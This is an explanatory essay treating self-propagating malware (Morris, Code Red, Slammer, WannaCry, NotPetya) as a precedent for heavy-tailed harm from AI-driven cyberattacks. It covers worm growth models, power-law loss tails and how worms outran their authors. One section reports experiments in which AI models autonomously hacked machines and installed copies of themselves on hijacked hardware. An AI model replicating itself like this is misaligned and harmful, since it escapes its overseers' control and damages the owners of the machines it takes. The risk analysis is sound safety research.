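# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for extreme harm from AI-driven attacks

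## What worms, wipers and heavy tails are

A computer worm is harmful software (malware) that copies itself from one computer to another, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, and WannaCry and NotPetya followed in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research non-profit GovAI, describes the 2017 worms as plausibly the two most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

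Worms also interest people concerned mainly with artificial intelligence, because they are a rare older case of a machine process causing harm with nobody steering it. Forecasters often estimate how bad a kind of event could get from the worst cases so far, and AI systems acting on their own have not yet caused a disaster large enough to use for this. The question is how much evidence the record of worms provides about the worst harm that could come from attacks AI helps build or carries out itself.

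### An imaginary outbreak

Suppose 2 million office computers run the same printer-sharing program, and the program has a flaw. An overlong print request spills into a part of memory where the computer treats it as instructions. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

An attacker finds the flaw and writes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain access or control. Here the exploit is a print request with exactly the right excess data at the end. Halstead and Righetti point out that finding flaws and writing exploits require different skills. In 2025 the leading AI models were already good at finding flaws but still weak at writing exploits. Models became much better at writing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

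So far the attacker can get into one machine at a time. To make a worm, she adds a routine that sends the exploit to other addresses on the network and, wherever it works, copies the whole package across and starts it. Each new copy does the same. With a doubling time of one hour, one infected machine becomes about a million in 20 hours. Growth must stop soon after, because only 2 million computers (the vulnerable pool) have the flaw.

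The payload is the part of malware that does the intended harm, as distinct from the part that spreads it. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key. A wiper is built to destroy data, though it can pose as ransomware by demanding payment for a key that does not exist. Both terms describe what the malware does to a machine, regardless of how it got there. An intruder can plant a wiper by hand on one company's servers, and a worm with no payload can still jam networks with its own traffic.

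Strictly speaking, a virus inserts itself into another program or document and runs when somebody opens it. The printer worm doesn't need anyone to open it. The distinction isn't always this clear, since many early worms travelled as email attachments and didn't spread until people opened them. Everyday usage is even looser. For example, *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, uses "virus" for almost any malware.

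Eventually the maker learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, a software update that removes it. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, but the exploit still works on every computer without the update. The maker may need a week to write the patch and owners may need months to install it, and the worm can keep spreading throughout that time.

Some exploits suit worms far better than others. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" only if it needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. The printer exploit works on too few systems to qualify. Halstead and Righetti consider making elite exploits the main technical obstacle for an attacker who wants to cause another WannaCry.

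### Heavy tails

Some quantities, such as human height, stay close to their average. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the tallest adult man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Among American towns, New York has at least 150,000 times the population of a place in Virginia with 52 inhabitants. Town sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large cases are common enough to dominate the total or the average.

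The standard formula for such a tail is the power law. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (x/m)^−α

The number α (alpha) is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. At an alpha of 0.7, a loss ten times larger is about 5 times rarer, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. At an alpha of 1.5 it is about 32 times rarer. One step of that kind looks harmless, but the steps multiply. Take 1,000 imaginary outbreaks that each cost at least $1 million, and count how many should pass each mark:

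| Loss above | Outbreaks at alpha 0.7 | Outbreaks at alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10 million | 200 | 32 |
| $100 million | 40 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 8 | 0.03 |
| $10 billion | 1.6 | 0.001 |

The heavier tail implies one or two $10 billion outbreaks per thousand, on average, while the lighter one implies about one per million.

The same arithmetic explains how losses can have an infinite mean. At an alpha of 0.7, outbreaks that are 10 times as costly are 5 times rarer, so each tenfold band of losses adds about twice as much to the total as the band below it, and the sum grows without limit. At an alpha of 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the one before, and the sum converges. An uncapped power law has no finite average when alpha is 1 or less.

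The average of any list of real losses is finite, but Newman explains that it is not a reliable guide to the next list, because one huge event can outweigh everything before it. Insurers have seen a mild version of this. In a survey of the French market that Lopez and colleagues cite, cyber insurers' losses came to 167% of premiums. Leaving out 4 of the 182 claims, about 2% of them, cut that figure roughly in half, to 85%.

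A worm cannot infect more computers than exist, however, and a cyber loss, as Lopez and colleagues put it, "may be huge, but it is not infinite". Newman likewise measures a war's intensity on a limited scale, battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries involved, and the worst war in his data reached 382. Yet the power law that fits those wars has an infinite mean, because the formula has no upper limit. (Newman's exponents describe a different curve and are one higher than alpha; subtracting 1 gives about 0.8 for wars and 1.3 for the populations of American cities.)

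Even with a ceiling on losses, if the tail is heavy enough, the expected loss depends largely on where one thinks the ceiling is. In the same imaginary outbreaks, with an alpha of 0.7, the average loss is about $50 million if no loss is counted as more than $10 billion, about $100 million if the cap is $100 billion, and about $210 million if it is $1 trillion. With an alpha of 1.5, the average is about $3 million under all three caps. Past losses are a poor guide to where the ceiling is because none of them may have come near it.

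Short records also mislead because a few decades of worms may not include a really bad one. The typical largest event in a sample grows in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/α. With ten times as many outbreaks, the largest should be about 27 times as large if α is 0.7 and about 5 times as large if α is 1.5, until outbreaks reach the ceiling on their size.

We need data to estimate how heavy the tail of cyber losses is, and skewed data alone don't prove a power law. Newman lists several quantities that span many orders of magnitude but follow some other curve, such as the sizes of forest fires, whose distribution may follow a power law up to a point and then fall off much faster. With only a handful of large events, it is hard to tell a power law from these other curves, and their predictions differ most for the largest events, which matter most.

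### From worms to AI-driven attacks

The case for treating worms as a precedent runs in four steps.

1. Self-copying removes the human effort per victim. A burglar works for every house, while the author of a worm works once. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe the attacker's cost for each further machine as close to zero.
2. Once effort no longer limits an outbreak, its size depends on how fast it grows and on what stops it: a patch, a shortage of vulnerable machines, a bug in the worm, a defender who disconnects the network. What the author wanted limits the damage only if the author managed to write that limit into the code.
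3. Growth compounds, so small differences in speed or in the moment of stopping become very large differences in final size. The largest few outbreaks then account for most of the harm.
4. AI removes further limits that held earlier worms back, so the worst AI-driven attacks could be larger than the worst worms.

The claim about effort is nearly true by definition, though an attacker who hopes to collect ransoms still has to do some work for each victim. The claim that the largest cases dominate is statistical. It could be true of the number of infected machines but not of the money lost, since losing a million home computers may cost less than losing one shipping company's servers. The argument depends most on the step to AI, which has the least historical evidence and covers two different things.

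An AI-assisted worm is one that AI helped to build but whose code is fixed once it is released. Halstead and Righetti assess only this kind and leave out worms that can "agentically" change their code after release. AI removes the shortage of skill in building worms, but the worm itself behaves like earlier ones, and patching the flaws it uses still ends it. The obvious effect is more attempts. Under a heavy tail, more outbreaks bring a larger worst case even if each one is no more dangerous than before.

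An AI-driven worm runs an AI model during the attack to choose a method for each target. Guan and colleagues call this "generated logic" and the older approach "encoded logic". The difference matters most for stopping an outbreak. If the printer worm were AI-driven, it might still break into a computer with the printer patch through a weak password or a newly announced flaw. The vulnerable pool would include every machine with any weakness the model could find and use. Guan and colleagues built such a worm and released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to about 20 of them on average, running its model on hardware it had taken over. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) also got models to break into machines and install working copies of themselves, which could then repeat the process.

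These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they are much weaker evidence of how far it would spread in the wild. Guan and colleagues deliberately seeded their network with weaknesses, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that patching, isolating infected machines and segmenting the network would still block the worm's paths. Carrying a model can also slow a worm down. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as cheap TV boxes, but that their numbers may take days to double. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the study's successful end-to-end tests were simplified, with some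 security steps removed. It is therefore fair to read the evidence as showing that AI removes further limits on worms, but not all of them.

Economic damage also has to be distinguished from deaths. Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage, such as lost revenue and the cost of repairs, and set aside health and geopolitical effects as too hard to quantify. The thresholds they quote for a catastrophe are also in dollars: $1 billion in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and more than $100 billion in OpenAI's safety framework. But many people who worry about extreme harm from AI have mass death in mind, and there is no fixed rate for converting dollars of damage into deaths. A patient may die because a hospital loses its records for a day, even though the loss adds very little to the economic total, and a manufacturer can lose a billion dollars of sales without anyone being hurt.

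Economic losses and deaths can have different tail exponents and different ceilings. Wiping every office computer in the world would be an unprecedented economic catastrophe, but the number of deaths would depend on what else stopped working, such as ambulance dispatch or the water supply. Halstead and Righetti think that damaging physical systems through a cyberattack is very challenging, and they exclude such attacks from their estimates. Anyone who argues from the cost of past worms to a death toll from AI therefore needs a fifth step, with its own evidence, showing how the loss of data would lead to deaths.

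## How a worm grows, what stops it, and why outbreak sizes vary so much

Each copy of a worm has to find its own targets, and many worms try addresses at random. Nearly every attempt fails, because most of the about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, lead to no machine or to one without the flaw the worm exploits. How fast a copy infects others depends on how many addresses it tries per second and what share of addresses is vulnerable.

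Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, shows how the rate of attempts and the number of vulnerable machines together determine how fast a worm grows. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that early copies averaged about 4,000 attempts per second and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. With 75,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, about one attempt in 57,000 succeeds, so each copy should infect about four new machines a minute. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put the actual early rate at about seven a minute, perhaps because more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable.

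A worm that searches at random grows faster when more machines are vulnerable. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines doubles how many each copy hits per minute.

### The logistic model

Let I be the number of infected machines and K the vulnerable pool. Let β (beta) be the number of further machines that one copy infects per hour at the start, when almost the whole pool is still free. The standard model of a worm outbreak is the logistic equation:

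dI/dt = βI(1 − I/K)

The term βI is compounding growth. The bracket is the share of the pool that is still uninfected, so it is the share of would-be hits that aren't wasted on machines the worm already holds. If the outbreak starts from I₀ machines, the solution is

I(t) = K / (1 + (K/I₀ − 1)e^(−βt))

Early on this is almost pure exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69/β (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth in machines per hour peaks when half the pool is infected and then falls off in mirror image, which gives the curve its S shape. Here is the printer worm again, with its one-hour doubling time and pool of 2 million:

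| Hours | Unlimited growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 0.7 million |
| 22 | 4.2 million | 1.4 million |
| 25 | 34 million | 1.9 million |

The worm takes about 18 hours to infect the first 200,000 machines and about 6 hours to infect the next 1.6 million. Going from 10% to 90% of the pool takes 6.3 doubling times, however large the pool is.

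In this model every outbreak eventually infects every machine in its pool, because nobody cleans the infected ones. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the versions epidemiologists use when the infected can recover. If owners clean infected machines at a rate μ (mu) per hour, and cleaned machines stay immune, a copy survives for 1/μ hours on average and infects β/μ other machines. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀. An outbreak can take off if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The printer worm has a β of 0.69, so owners would have to clean the average infected machine within about an hour and a half to stop it.

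Patching machines before a worm is released also lowers R₀. If R₀ would be 4 with nobody patched, patching three quarters of the machines brings it down to the threshold of 1. Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance, for instance if an owner happens to clean the first infected machine before it infects another. In the simplest version of the model, an outbreak that starts from one machine dies out with probability 1/R₀, so a worm with an R₀ of 2 fails on half its releases.

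All of this assumes that any machine can reach any other. On a real network, the threshold also depends on which machines are connected to each other. Chernikova and colleagues measure this with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, which rises as a network becomes more densely connected. It is 999 for 1,000 machines that are all linked to each other, and 11 for a random network of 1,000 machines with about 10 links each. A worm therefore needs a ratio of infection rate to cleaning rate about 90 times higher to take off on the sparse network. In simulations on artificial networks and on three real ones, which included email and social-network data, outbreaks took off roughly where this formula predicts. The advice to divide company networks into segments rests on the same arithmetic.

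### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, about two weeks after Microsoft released a patch. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked it from a research network that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses, which the worm's random probes were bound to reach. The first version spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. A version without this mistake appeared on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak of over 2,000 a minute.

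A logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.6 per hour and a pool of 360,000 machines fits the counts reasonably well. Growth was already slowing when the copies stopped spreading at midnight UTC. The worm's author had programmed them to switch from spreading to attacking the White House website on the 20th of the month. An earlier stop could have made the outbreak much smaller, since the fitted curve gives only about 14,000 infected machines four hours after the second version appeared, a twenty-fifth of the final number.

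The worm became active again on August 1 and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. Moore and colleagues think patching explains the drop from the first outbreak. But patching had been slow. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share of the original victims rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because its whole code fitted into one small packet that needed no reply. A Code Red copy had to wait for a reply or a timeout before it could continue, and made about 11 attempts per second, whereas a Slammer copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. According to Moore and colleagues, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes, partly because the worm's traffic was clogging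 the network. Many sites blocked that traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

The published doubling times for these two worms, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, are too long. They match the average time one copy took to infect one more machine, which is 60 seconds divided by 7 (8.6 seconds) for Slammer and an hour divided by 1.6 (37.5 minutes) for Code Red. But new copies start infecting other machines immediately, so the total grows about 2.7-fold in that time. In the logistic model, the same growth rates imply doubling times of about 6 seconds and 26 minutes. With either set of figures, Slammer grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

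The Witty worm appeared in March 2004 and spread through a flaw in firewall products from the company Internet Security Systems (Shannon and Moore, 2004, *The Spread of the Witty Worm*). Researchers had discovered the flaw earlier that month. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2004) reported that Witty compromised about 12,000 machines, nearly all those running the vulnerable software. Mikko (2004), writing for the antivirus company F-Secure in *Witty once more*, thought 12,000 was too low. Witty's payload damaged its hosts, and many corrupted themselves almost at once, before sending enough traffic for anyone to notice. Such a payload also limits a worm's spread, because a wrecked machine cannot infect others.

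Witty confirmed a warning from the Slammer studies. Moore and colleagues had calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a pool of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, which made less popular software a worthwhile target too. Attackers had previously seen little point in aiming randomly searching worms at pools of that size or smaller, because so few attempts would hit.

*How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had predicted worms of this speed on theoretical grounds. The faster designs generally replace random search with a list of targets drawn up in advance, which removes most of the wasted attempts and the slow start. An early analysis that Mikko cites concluded that Witty had probably used such a list. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated the extreme case, in which the attacker already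 knows every vulnerable machine, and found that a worm could reach 95% of a million machines in about half a second. Staniford and colleagues had earlier estimated under 30 seconds for a million machines. These are simulated times, and they leave out the work of compiling the list, which could take long enough for somebody to notice.

Slammer grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red but infected only about a fifth as many machines. Both worms, and Witty, infected nearly all the machines vulnerable to them, so the number of vulnerable machines largely determined the size of each outbreak.

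The counts are uncertain. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw about 2 million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Address counts can also be too low, because a whole office behind one shared address looks like a single machine.

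### WannaCry's doubling time

Of the four outbreaks, only WannaCry was stopped before it reached most of its potential victims. It infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours before a researcher happened to trigger a kill switch in its code. *WannaCry* (2017), published by the researcher's employer, Kryptos Logic, likewise estimated that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, and that the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions without the kill switch.

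Halstead and Righetti put the worm's doubling time at about 1.2 hours, which is hard to reconcile with 230,000 infections in seven hours. At that rate, one infected machine would become about 57 in seven hours, so the worm would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start to reach 230,000. If it began with a single machine and grew at a constant rate, it must have doubled about every 24 minutes. Either doubling time could be right, depending on how many machines the attackers infected at the outset and whether growth slowed along the way.

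Laboratory work doesn't settle whether WannaCry grew exponentially in the 2017 outbreak. Halstead and Righetti cite Chernikova and colleagues as evidence that it did, but that study's data come from 15 runs on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines. Each run used a different combination of scanning threads and pauses between scans, and only 5 to 10 machines per run counted as infected. In 14 of the 15 runs, the best-fitting model had an extra state in which infected machines stop spreading the worm for a while and then resume. This state doesn't change the threshold for spread, which still depends on β/μ, the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The standard deviations of the fitted rates are often nearly as large as the estimates.

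WannaCry and NotPetya both used an exploit called EternalBlue. Nguyen, Alain and colleagues (2024), in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, released WannaCry ten times on a local network of 50 Windows 7 machines and found that it infected all 50 in about 14 minutes on average. They detected infections by watching for the malware's process on each machine, whereas Chernikova and colleagues counted a machine only once it tried to infect others, which may be why Chernikova's team found so few infected machines.

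Infections in the 50-host test did not grow exponentially. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that 50 hosts may be too few to show the acceleration, and Halstead and Righetti give the result little weight for the same reason. That seems mostly right. Going from 1 infected machine to 50 takes fewer than six doublings, and uninfected machines start to run short after four or five. New infections did speed up for the first 700 seconds, as more machines began spreading the worm, and then slowed as targets ran out.

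NotPetya's spread in the same laboratory is a better reason not to assume exponential growth. Each new copy searched the local network, then waited about five minutes before attacking other machines. Once the original machine began attacking, it infected another machine every five seconds. It had infected all 49 before any of its copies could start, so the number of infections rose linearly. Even a program that can copy itself indefinitely can spread without compounding if each copy starts work too late.

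The test also shows that quoting a single doubling time for a worm can be misleading. The worm went from 1 machine to 50 in 14 minutes, an average of one doubling every two and a half minutes, which is much faster than either estimate for the internet as a whole. The laboratory's local network had vulnerable machines close at hand, while a worm that searches the whole internet wastes most of its attempts.

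### How random stopping produces a heavy tail

Suppose an outbreak starts from one machine and grows exponentially at a rate λ (lambda) per hour, so that after t hours it has reached e^(λt) machines. Suppose also that an event such as somebody finding a kill switch can end the whole outbreak at once, and that such an event occurs at a constant rate of δ (delta) per hour. The chance that the outbreak is still growing after t hours is then e^(−δt).

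To pass x machines, the outbreak has to last for ln(x)/λ hours. The chance of that is

P(size > x) = e^(−δ·ln(x)/λ) = x^(−δ/λ)

This is a power law with a tail exponent of α = δ/λ. An outbreak's size grows exponentially with time, while the chance that it is still growing falls exponentially, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. Reed and Hughes showed in 2002 that the same holds for anything that grows exponentially and stops at an exponentially distributed random time.

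The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Take a doubling time of 1.2 hours and an average of 7 hours until something stops the outbreak. Then λ is 0.58, δ is 0.14, and α is about 0.25, far below the value of 1 at which an uncapped power law loses its finite average. Half of all such outbreaks would end with fewer than 16 machines infected. But an outbreak ten times as large would be only 1.8 times as rare, so the average depends almost entirely on where growth runs out of machines:

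| Vulnerable pool | Share of outbreaks that fill it | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2% | 42,000 machines |
| 10 million | 1.8% | 240,000 machines |
| 100 million | 1.0% | 1.3 million machines |
| 400 million | 0.7% | 3.8 million machines |

The last row uses the figure that Halstead and Righetti give for computers running Windows 8 or earlier in 2017, which is the pool WannaCry would have had if nobody had installed the patch. The 0.7% of outbreaks that fill this pool contribute three quarters of the average. (The table assumes that growth continues at full speed until the pool is full. If it slows along the logistic curve, the averages fall by about a sixth and the pattern stays the same.)

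We can't determine the average stopping time from one outbreak. Even if the stopping rate is constant, a single observation of 7 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the true average, which corresponds to values of α from 0.9 down to 0.006. WannaCry is also a biased choice, because it is famous for spreading so far before anything stopped it, and a worm that died after 16 machines would not be used as an example.

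The growth rate is nearly as uncertain. If the doubling time is 24 minutes instead of 1.2 hours, α falls to about 0.08. About a fifth of outbreaks would then infect an entire pool of 400 million machines, and the average outbreak would infect close to 90 million instead of 3.8 million.

### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that an outbreak is as easy to stop in its first hour as in its twentieth. Three infected machines attract no attention, but 3 million set off alarms everywhere, and by then defenders have had time to analyse the worm. If the stopping rate rises in proportion to time, the chance of passing x machines falls with the square of ln(x). That is close to the tail of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. A lognormal is skewed, but its average is finite, and its largest events are much rarer than a power law implies.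 The next table keeps the 1.2-hour doubling time and the 7-hour average and ignores any limit from the pool:

| Outbreak passes | Constant stopping rate | Steadily rising stopping rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machines | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million machines | 1 in 32 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million machines | 1 in 100 | less than 1 in 10 million |

The two assumptions are hard to tell apart among small outbreaks, and they differ by a factor of over 100,000 among the largest.

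Whether the response strengthens in time depends on the worm. Against Slammer, people had no effect on the number of infections because the outbreak was practically over before they acted. A worm that doubles about every hour gives them more time. Halstead and Righetti expect its growth to slow considerably once a third to a half of vulnerable systems are infected, and they expect defenders to use that time to disconnect and patch machines. But they note that an attacker could delay the payload until the worm has spread widely, so that defenders notice it late, though this makes the worm harder to write. In August 2001, CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, had a similar delay. Each copy lay dormant for a day before spreading, which made it harder to trace how a machine had become infected.

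A defence can also spread from machine to machine, as a worm does. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* simulates a worm modelled on Code Red. When a fixed number of servers handed out the patch, infections peaked at about 230,000 machines. When patched machines passed the patch on to others, twice as fast as the worm spread, the peak was about 1,800. Real patching in 2001 was far slower, but the simulation shows why a defence that spreads by itself would reduce the chance of a very large outbreak far more than one that works at a fixed pace.

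Saturation is a more serious problem for the derivation, which yields a power law only if outbreaks end at random while they still have room to grow. Of the four measured outbreaks, only WannaCry clearly ended that way. Code Red stopped at a fixed time chosen by its author, when it had few machines left to find. If most worms infect nearly all the machines they can, the distribution of outbreak sizes will match the distribution of vulnerable pool sizes. It could still have a heavy tail, because a few programs run on hundreds of millions of machines and most run on very few. But we could then infer little about its shape from δ/λ.

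Worms also differ in speed, which has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all worms grow fast and have an α of 0.25, while the other half grow more slowly and have an α of 1.5. About 1 in 6 of the fast worms would infect more than 1,000 machines, compared with about 1 in 30,000 of the slow ones, so nearly all outbreaks of that size would come from the fast group. Estimating α mainly from small outbreaks would mix the two groups and make very large outbreaks look rarer than they are.

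Differences in growth rate can produce very unequal outbreak sizes even if every worm is stopped after the same time. If defenders always needed exactly 20 hours, a worm that doubled every 1.2 hours would reach about 100,000 machines, and one that doubled every hour would reach about a million. If growth rates follow a bell curve across worms, a fixed stopping time gives a lognormal distribution of sizes rather than a power law. The derivation therefore shows one way worms could produce a power law, but not whether they do.

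### Growth rate, stopping rate and vulnerable pool

Under any of these assumptions, the size of an outbreak depends on how fast the worm grows, how soon something stops it, and how many machines it could infect. The first two matter mainly through their ratio. If attackers halve the doubling time and defenders halve the time they need to stop an outbreak, the distribution of sizes does not change. With a constant stopping rate, α rises above 1 only when the doubling time is more than about 0.7 times the average time to a stop, or nearly 5 hours if that average is 7 hours. If the worm doubles more slowly than that, the number of machines it could infect hardly matters, because very few outbreaks get near that limit. An AI model that steers the spread could change all three quantities, though not necessarily all in the attacker's favour.

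The three are also linked, because a worm that searches at random finds targets at a rate proportional to how many exist. Suppose that, in the illustration with a pool of 400 million, owners patch half the machines before the worm appears. This cuts the pool to 200 million and also halves the growth rate, so α doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The average outbreak then drops from 3.8 million machines to about 28,000, a reduction of more than 99%. Patching half the machines would help less against a worm that works from a list of targets or spreads mainly inside office networks, because it would slow such a worm much less.

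## How Morris, WannaCry and NotPetya outran their authors

In 1988, Robert Morris wrote code into his worm to limit its damage, and NotPetya's developers may have done the same. Both worms still did far more harm than such limits should have allowed. WannaCry's code contained an off switch, though its developers probably didn't intend it as one.

The harm a worm does can be intended, foreseen or unforeseen. Halstead and Righetti apply this distinction to the 2017 worms. They think WannaCry was meant to raise money for North Korea, and that its authors foresaw severe economic harm as a side effect. They think NotPetya was meant to damage Ukraine, and that its authors did not foresee the harm to companies in Russia.

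Real cases don't always fit these categories. Ransomware is meant to lock victims out, but a cancelled hospital appointment is a side effect. People can also foresee a harm without expecting it, like a driver who runs a red light knowing he could hit someone. Lawyers call this recklessness. Much of the disagreement about NotPetya is over whether its authors were reckless or simply mistaken.

If every very harmful worm so far came from someone who wanted or accepted the harm, we could forecast the risk by counting the capable people who are that malicious or that careless. If great harm can also come from people who tried to avoid it, that count is too low.

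### The Morris worm

Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. He began writing his worm in October 1988 and released it on November 2 from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The Second Circuit, which upheld his conviction on appeal in *United States v. Morris* (1991), accepted that he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

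The worm had four ways into a machine. It used a flaw in sendmail, a program that handled email, and another in finger, which looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited machines that let in each other's users without a password. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, notes that it did not try to destroy data or leave behind anything that would activate later.

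Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down, make the worm easier to spot and eventually cause a crash, so each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. But an administrator could have protected a machine with a fake program that always reported an existing copy, so Morris made the worm stay anyway one time in seven. The code differed slightly from the court's description. According to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), one copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal", meaning that it never again took part in reducing the number of copies on its machine.

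One in seven was far too often for restarts to keep up. Morris expected them to clear out surplus copies, since shutting down a machine killed the worm and most machines shut down every week or two. Suppose every machine on a local network already has the worm, each copy breaks into one of them every hour, and machines restart once a week. A copy then makes 168 break-ins before a restart removes it, and 24 of those leave another immortal copy, so immortal copies have an R₀ of 24 in the epidemic model. Morris would have needed a ratio below 1 in 168 to stop them from multiplying.

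The real worm could multiply even faster. Spafford found a fault in its main loop. When a copy failed to infect a new machine elsewhere, it tried one on the local network, and it could do this on every pass, roughly every three minutes. At 20 break-ins an hour, each copy would produce almost three immortal copies an hour, and their number would double about every 15 minutes until they ran out of local targets or the machines stopped working.

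The timeline in *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) shows how quickly the Morris worm overloaded machines. It reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Within an hour, the machine's load, the number of processes waiting to run, had risen to 100. The normal load at night was below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

The Morris worm's check for other copies on the same machine often failed even when a copy carried it out. Eichin and Rochlis report that when several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, one took over answering later checks and the others could no longer be told to quit. On a heavily loaded machine, the exchange between copies could time out and the new copy would keep running, so overload disabled the mechanism meant to prevent it. Even a copy that was going to quit first gathered its lists of targets and tried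 the obvious passwords on every account, so it kept using the machine for some time.

According to the court, the overload happened because Morris underestimated how often copies would check whether a machine was already infected. Spafford also thought the immortal copies were probably the main cause, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing faults. If Eichin and Rochlis are right, a better ratio would have slowed the build-up of copies but not prevented it. Morris had tested parts of the worm at Cornell in October, but a few test machines could hardly have shown him how thousands of copies would interact.

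The overload also led to the worm's defeat by making people notice it. A worm that worked as Morris intended could have spread undetected for much longer.

Morris realised within hours that he had lost control, and he called Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. The warning did almost no good, partly because a mail relay on its route was down for most of the crisis. It reached MIT about 50 hours after he sent it, according to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, although their text gives a delay of about 26 hours. Many sites had also shut off email to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis considered this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the instructions for stopping it were sent by email.

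Others worked out the defence without Morris's help. A programmer at Berkeley sent out the first fix before 6 a.m. on Thursday, though it closed only one of the ways in. That evening, staff at Purdue confirmed that creating a directory with a particular name blocked infection altogether. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, later investigated and reported that most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release (GAO, 1989). A few copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

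### The count of 6,000 machines

Most accounts say the Morris worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. The number comes from an interview that MIT staff gave to a television crew on the Thursday night. They said the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 machines, and some then wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000.

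GAO found no official count and noted that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford puts the share at less than 5%, which would be under 3,000 machines. Neither estimate comes from a proper census, but both rest on more evidence than the 6,000 figure, which is probably at least twice the true number.

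Even by the lower figures, the disruption was serious. Most of the country's major research centres had infected machines, and many sites disconnected from the network, so the worm also affected people whose computers were not infected.

### What Morris intended

Morris's conviction does not show that he meant to cause damage, because the only intent prosecutors had to prove was to gain unauthorised access. The law punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and thereby caused at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed, largely because the 1984 version of the law had stated the mental requirement twice, once for access and once for damage, and Congress kept only the first when it rewrote the provision in 1986. Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400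 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since amended the law to treat intentional damage and reckless damage as separate offences.

Spafford concluded in 1988 that the worm was benign in intent, provided that only one version of it existed. He was more guarded a year later. He still took the lack of a payload as a sign that Morris had not planned to destroy data. But the code had no way to halt the spread, and starting it took such a complicated command that an accidental release was unlikely. Cornell's inquiry had also reported comments in the code that suggested a worse intent. Spafford thought Morris might have meant to clog the network all along.

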